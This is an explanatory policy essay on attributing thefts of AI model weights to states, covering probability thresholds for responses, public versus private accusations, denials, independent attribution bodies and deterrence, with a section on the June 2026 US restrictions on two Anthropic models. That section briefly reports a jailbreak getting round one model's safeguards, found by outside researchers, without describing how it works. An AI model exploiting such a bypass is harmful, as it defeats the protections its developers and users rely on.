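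The threshold for responding depends only on how bad it is to blame an innocent state compared with leaving a guilty one unanswered. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If blaming an innocent state is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75, and if it is nine times as bad, 0.9. Analysts who estimate a 0.87 probability that state X is responsible after one clue could support a response at a ratio of three but not at a ratio of nine. If they find two clues but allow a 10% chance that someone framed X, their estimate is 0.77, which barely passes at a ratio of three.

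*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) derives the same rule from a mathematical model of retaliation. The victim gains y by punishing the guilty party and loses 1 − y by punishing an innocent one, so it retaliates only if its belief in the suspect's guilt exceeds 1 − y. This is the formula above with B = y and C = 1 − y.

C can be very large. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, the US Defense Department found that intruders were taking data from military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. According to Baliga and colleagues, investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

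B covers only what a response could still save, for example by making the thief's government less likely to steal the next model. It is easy to overestimate B by including the value of the stolen weights, which are gone whether or not the government responds. If a response would achieve nothing, B is close to zero, and even near certainty about who stole the weights doesn't justify responding.

The rule also has to allow for waiting. Suppose C is 3 and B is 1, and police will be able to read a seized server in two weeks, which should settle the question. The loss from waiting two weeks might be only 0.1, so the threshold for acting today rises to 3 ÷ 3.1, or about 0.97. A government that is 87% sure should wait for the server.

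### How much proof each response needs

The table applies the rule to responses to the Corvane theft. The cost ratios are invented, and officials could reasonably choose others.

| Response | What officials need to believe | C ÷ B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a suspect's accounts or network access | The suspect may be involved | 1 to 19 | 0.05 |
| Warning allies and other developers | The threat may be real | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
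| Protesting privately to the ministry | The ministry ordered the theft | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Sanctions on the firm | The firm took the weights | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Countermeasures against the state | The state is legally responsible for an unlawful act | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| Indictment | A particular person committed a crime | – | Set by law |

A government should base each response on how likely it is that the target of that response was responsible. Suppose analysts are 95% sure that grebe's firm copied the weights and 57% sure that it did so on the ministry's orders. The government could impose sanctions on the firm and protest to the ministry, but it should not take countermeasures against the state. Countermeasures would also require it to show that the theft broke international law, which is doubtful if the theft was ordinary spying.

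When the threshold for acting is below 0.5, a government can act against several suspects for the same theft. If Corvane's analysts think there is a 30% chance that each of two customers helped the thief, the company can suspend both. If only one of them helped, imposing sanctions on both would punish an innocent customer.

A grand jury needs probable cause to indict, whatever the diplomatic consequences. But prosecutors may decline to seek an indictment if a trial would expose a secret source.

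### The Claude restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models, and unnamed officials linked the decision to China. The case concerned access to the models, and no official claimed that anyone had taken weights. But it shows how little the public may learn about a suspicion that contributes to a government's decision.

Anthropic had given its Claude Mythos 5 model only to selected organisations because the model was good at finding security flaws. In June the company released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, and the company switched both off for everyone. The next day Semafor, citing one unnamed person, reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed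 Mythos. Semafor added that it was unclear which group this was, how it had got access or how the White House had found out.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a different reason. He said the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak. *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it narrow and said it didn't justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company. It also reports that the government suspected the Chinese-linked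 group of having used the jailbreak Amazon had found. Semafor's story did not make that connection.

Later reports suggested a less dramatic explanation. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quoted the White House's claim that Mythos had gone to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said this was a global telecom company whose access Anthropic had already revoked. The *Washington Post*, citing two White House officials, said the company was South Korean and suspected of links with China. According to Dong-Ilbo's *美, 앤스로픽 AI 외국인 차단뒤엔…中연계 의심 韓통신사* (2026), the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more without promptly identifying them. If Semafor's source meant the same company, the suspected "group" was a customer to which Anthropic had given access.

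The *Post* did not name the company. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *미, 앤트로픽 AI 수출 통제 이유로 K통신사 거론 촉각* reported that SK Telecom was the only one of South Korea's three mobile operators with official access to Mythos, and that the company called any link to China completely untrue. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* reported that the other two also denied involvement. People in the Korean industry guessed that the suspicion arose because operators used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. SK Telecom said it used no Chinese equipment, but Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that all three operators were understood to have Huawei equipment in their fixed-line networks. Buying equipment from Huawei is very different from working for the Chinese state.

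The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes an arrangement in which Anthropic would let federal authorities test new models before release and work with other companies on a common way to score jailbreaks. The announcement concerned jailbreaks and cooperation with the government, and Bove mentions no finding about China. No official appears to have published evidence, then or since, that a China-linked group used either model.

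Under the threshold rule, a weak suspicion was enough for Anthropic to revoke one customer's access, because a mistake would have done little harm and been easy to reverse. Withdrawing both models worldwide was far more harmful. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* quotes Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, who warns that export controls encourage customers to find other suppliers and that open Chinese models could benefit. It would take much stronger evidence about China to justify that harm. The jailbreak was a better reason for the ban because anyone could have exploited it, so the government didn't need to know who had.

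### Naming the state, telling it privately or staying silent

Once a government believes it knows who was responsible, it has to decide whom to tell. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, list three options: announcing the finding, telling the accused state privately, or keeping it within the government and perhaps a few partners. They argue that officials should set their goals before an intrusion happens, so that they aren't rushed into a response. They also argue that more public attribution isn't always better.

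A government can have several reasons to name the state:

- It can show what behaviour it considers unacceptable, and so help to set rules that other states might follow.
- It can try to change the accused state's behaviour through shame, or prepare the ground for sanctions.
- It can disrupt the hackers, who may have to replace tools and servers once these become public.
- It can get potential victims to act. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said network administrators fixed a flaw faster when they heard that a foreign intelligence service was exploiting it.
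- It can build a coalition with allies that face the same threat.
- It can show that its intelligence agencies are competent, which helps them at budget time.

After a weight theft, warning other developers is probably the strongest of these reasons. They may have the same intruders in their networks, and they could check their logs for the Rotterdam server. But they need the server's address more than the ministry's name, so the government can warn them without naming anyone.

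Governments stay silent mainly to protect sources. If Corvane's government lost its access to an officer's messages by making an accusation, it would also lose a way to learn where the weights went, which may be worth more than the accusation. Egloff and Smeets note that disclosure can occasionally yield intelligence too, because hackers sometimes reveal more about themselves as they rush to clean up. A government can also choose which of the hackers' methods to reveal, hoping they will switch to ones it can see better.

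A theft of weights may also be a poor case for setting rules. Egloff and Smeets advise against starting with espionage if the aim is to explain what a government considers illegitimate. Whether the theft is a poor case may depend on how the thief uses the model. In September 2015 the United States and China agreed not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give their companies a commercial advantage. A ministry that runs Corvane's model for its own analysts could claim to be spying as every state does. If it gave the model to a national AI company to sell, it would be doing what the 2015 agreement was meant to stop.

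Some states don't mind being accused. A government that wants to look like it can ignore international rules may even welcome an accusation, and one that wants to look technologically strong might not be embarrassed to have beaten an American company's security. Egloff and Smeets therefore distinguish between naming an actor and shaming it.

Speaking privately lets a government protest without forcing the other side to deny the charge in public. In September 2016 President Obama told President Putin face to face to stop interfering in the American election. A month later, the Obama administration accused Russia publicly. A private warning does less harm if the accuser is wrong, but it still reveals that the accuser knows something, and it doesn't help other potential victims.

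Egloff and Smeets illustrate their framework with the Dutch decision to expose a Russian operation. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four GRU officers in The Hague with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in a car parked beside the headquarters of the chemical weapons watchdog, the OPCW. The Netherlands expelled them and went public in October, with photographs, copies of their passports and a taxi receipt for a trip from a GRU building to the airport. Britain and the United States made related announcements the same day. Because the Dutch had caught the officers in person, they could publish strong evidence without revealing how they read anyone's messages. Corvane's government is unlikely to have evidence like this if the thief never leaves his own country.

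A government also can't count on choosing when the story comes out. Several intelligence services and security companies often follow the same hackers. Canada's signals intelligence agency and Kaspersky, for example, both tracked a French espionage operation. Corvane's incident-response firm might recognise the intruders at another client, or an employee might talk to a journalist, as people close to the investigation did in the SolarWinds and OPM cases. Egloff and Smeets recommend preparing a public statement early if a government has little control over the information.

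### Who gains from an accusation

The people who decide whether to name a state often have interests apart from the truth. The developer knows the most about the theft at first, and may prefer the world to think that an elite spy agency beat its defences even if the real cause was a password left in a public code repository. Accusing a state would also make the model look valuable. But a company that sells AI to customers in the suspected country might want to avoid naming it.

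A developer that is about to sell shares has more reason to avoid a dispute with the government. Bove notes that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May 2026 and had filed for a stock market listing when the government restricted its models, so a long fight with the administration could have threatened the sale. Such a company might go along with an official account it doubts, or keep quiet about one it thinks is wrong. Once a company is listed in the United States, it normally has to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors, unless the attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. The company has to describe the incident but doesn't have to say who was responsible.

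Governments may want to blame a rival or to avoid a crisis with one. An accusation might help win support for export controls, and it can shift attention away from a security agency that missed the theft. The wish to avoid a crisis may explain some of the silence over the OPM breach before President Xi's visit. Rupp (2024), in *Striking the Right Balance*, observes that states typically attribute operations to their adversaries. If an ally's intelligence service had stolen Corvane's weights, the government would probably complain in private and leave the theft publicly unattributed.

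Allies have their own reasons to hesitate before joining an accusation. The European Union can impose sanctions only if all its member states agree, and the people and organizations it sanctions can challenge the decision in its courts. EU governments therefore need evidence that a judge can examine, while the American evidence may be an intercepted message that Washington won't release. In July 2021 the EU said the Microsoft Exchange intrusions had come from Chinese territory, while the United States blamed China's Ministry of State Security. An ally asked to support an accusation over stolen weights could test a released model itself, but would have to trust the accuser about who ordered the theft.

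### Denials

Accused states usually deny everything, and they have become better at disputing the details. In May 2023 Microsoft and agencies from the United States and four allied countries reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had got into American infrastructure networks. In February 2024 the agencies added that the group was positioning itself to disrupt those networks in a crisis. China's foreign ministry called the agencies' 2023 advisory unprofessional and said its chain of evidence was incomplete.

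China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center then published a rival account in three reports between April and October 2024. The first claimed that Volt Typhoon was linked to a ransomware gang called Dark Power, partly because the two appeared to share IP addresses. Shared addresses are weak evidence, especially for a group that hides behind hijacked home and office routers. The report also claimed that American agencies had invented the Chinese connection to get larger budgets. The last report pointed out that the CIA had a tool called Marble that could disguise the origin of its malware. Marble's code, which WikiLeaks published in 2017, included sample text in Chinese, Russian and other languages. The tool shows that the CIA could plant false clues, but not that it did so in this case.

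The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had privately linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a meeting in Geneva the previous December. The Americans present took the remarks as an indirect admission and a warning. Outsiders can't treat them as a confession, because they were apparently ambiguous and the account comes from the American side. Still, the account suggests that investigators may learn little from a public denial about what a government would say in private.

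China also makes accusations. In April 2025 police in Harbin put three people on a wanted list, saying they were NSA agents who had attacked the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games. Foreign readers had little way to check that claim, just as Chinese readers have little way to check many American ones.

A denial can be true, so before dismissing one, Corvane's government should check whether a rival explanation fits the evidence. If the ministry says grebe's firm acted alone, for example, the ministry could hand over the payment records to support this. A refusal would be only weak evidence of guilt, because an innocent ministry might also be unwilling to show its accounts to a foreign government.

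The 2015 UN report says that states should substantiate their accusations, so accused governments can appeal to it. The General Assembly later called on all states to be guided by the report. But following it is voluntary, and it doesn't say who should receive or judge the evidence. Accusers can therefore say they have met the norm by briefing allies in secret, while the accused can say the norm requires publishing everything. Rupp takes a middle position, arguing that states should seek reasonable transparency and explain why they are going public.

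### Independent attribution bodies

An outside body could help resolve this dispute by examining the evidence. RAND's *Stateless Attribution* (2017) proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of technical experts from companies and universities and specialists in law and policy, without government members. The consortium would investigate major attacks with the victims' cooperation and publish its findings and methods so that other experts could check them. The Oxford Centre for Technology and Global Affairs' *Florian Egloff Publishes on the Public Attribution of Cyber Incidents* summarises a similar case for international mechanisms to strengthen trust in attributions, which are often opaque and impossible to verify.

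Critics doubt that a body without governments could learn enough. It could study logs and malware, but it would have no intercepted messages or spies, which are often the only way to show that a state gave an order. It also couldn't force a victim or a hosting company to hand over records. Its independence could be questioned too, because Microsoft commissioned RAND's study and many of the companies with the best data are American. Eichensehr has defended the current decentralised system, in which governments, companies and researchers make separate findings that can confirm or contradict one another.

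If governments are included, one of them can block the work. From 2009 a UN panel of experts monitored sanctions on North Korea, and in its last years it investigated dozens of suspected North Korean cyberattacks that took about $3 billion from cryptocurrency companies. It was probably the closest thing to an international body that attributed cyber thefts to a state. Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March 2024, and the panel shut down at the end of April.

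No consortium of the kind RAND proposed appears to exist. A narrower version might work for model weights, because comparing two models doesn't require secret intelligence. In the dispute over Pangu and Qwen, for example, a panel of university laboratories could have run several tests on both models and published the results. It could do the same for Corvane's model and a foreign company's, but it would know no more than anyone else about how the company got the weights.

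### Whether naming a state deters the next theft

Governments often justify public attribution as a deterrent. Baliga and colleagues' model helps show when that could work. In the model, each of several states may get a chance to attack. The victim doesn't see who attacked, but it sees a clue, which some attackers are more likely to leave than others. From the clue and its estimate of how aggressive each state is, the victim calculates how likely each state is to be guilty, and it retaliates against a state if that probability passes its threshold.

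A state attacks if the gain outweighs the added risk of retaliation. Suppose Corvane's alarm goes off after 60% of thefts by X and also 10% of the time when nobody has stolen anything, and the government retaliates against X after half of all alarms. Stealing then raises X's risk of retaliation from 5% to 30%, so X will hold back only if the weights are worth less to it than a quarter of the harm retaliation would do. False alarms weaken deterrence because X risks retaliation even when it doesn't steal, so it has less reason to hold back. One such false alarm came in 2018, when the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database that turned out to be a test commissioned by Michigan's Democratic Party.

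In the model, states also affect one another's chances of getting away with theft. Suppose X and Y are equally likely to steal when they get the chance, and both would leave the same clue. Each is then 50% likely to be guilty. If X becomes more aggressive, say seven times as likely to steal as Y, the same clue makes X 87.5% likely to be guilty and Y only 12.5%. Y can now steal with less risk, so it steals more often. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a policy aimed at one or two rivals encourages everyone else. If Washington is known to suspect China first whenever an American AI model is stolen, other states have more reason to try, and also to imitate Chinese hackers. In the model, false flags are more likely to imitate aggressive attackers and those whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute.

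Better evidence can weaken deterrence. Suppose analysts find the same clue in 125 thefts, 100 of them by X, so the clue makes X 80% likely to be guilty. A government that retaliates when it is at least 75% sure will retaliate against X every time. Analysts then invent a test that proves X's guilt in 50 of its 100 thefts and gives no result in the other 75 cases. X committed 50 of those 75 thefts, or 67%, so the government no longer retaliates for them. X is no longer punished for the 25 thefts that others committed, but half of its own thefts also go unpunished, so stealing has become more attractive.

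Part of the problem is that the government decides how to respond after the theft, when restraint looks sensible. Baliga and colleagues find that it would deter more if it could commit in advance to a policy, even one it would later regret following in a particular case. The best policy may still be to retaliate less when the evidence is particularly ambiguous. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it isn't. Governments may find such a promise hard to keep, because officials who agree to act on 67% confidence must accept being wrong a third of the time.

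The model is about retaliation, so an accusation deters only if it harms the accused state. The model also assumes that the victim always gains from punishing a guilty party. The United States didn't retaliate after Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into American military networks in the early 2000s, and Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* blames the problem of attribution. Even when the culprit is known, a victim may hold back because it fears escalation or wants to protect trade. Perfect attribution also won't deter a state that thinks frontier weights are worth any penalty it expects to face.

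Evidence from real cases is mixed. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of what happened after companies or governments exposed nine hacking groups. The groups paused their operations, but the disclosures failed to deter similar behaviour. The most encouraging case involves China's commercial hacking. In 2016 FireEye reported that the intrusions it could see by Chinese groups had fallen sharply since mid-2014, shortly after American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with stealing trade secrets. The fall began more than a year before the agreement between Obama and Xi, so the agreement can't explain all of it. But China was also reorganising its military, and some of its hackers may have become harder to see.

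Even a pause would probably protect weights less than it protects other secrets. A group that steals call records has to keep coming back for new ones, so losing its tools for six months sets it back. But a group that has already copied the weights loses little by stopping until there is a better model to steal.
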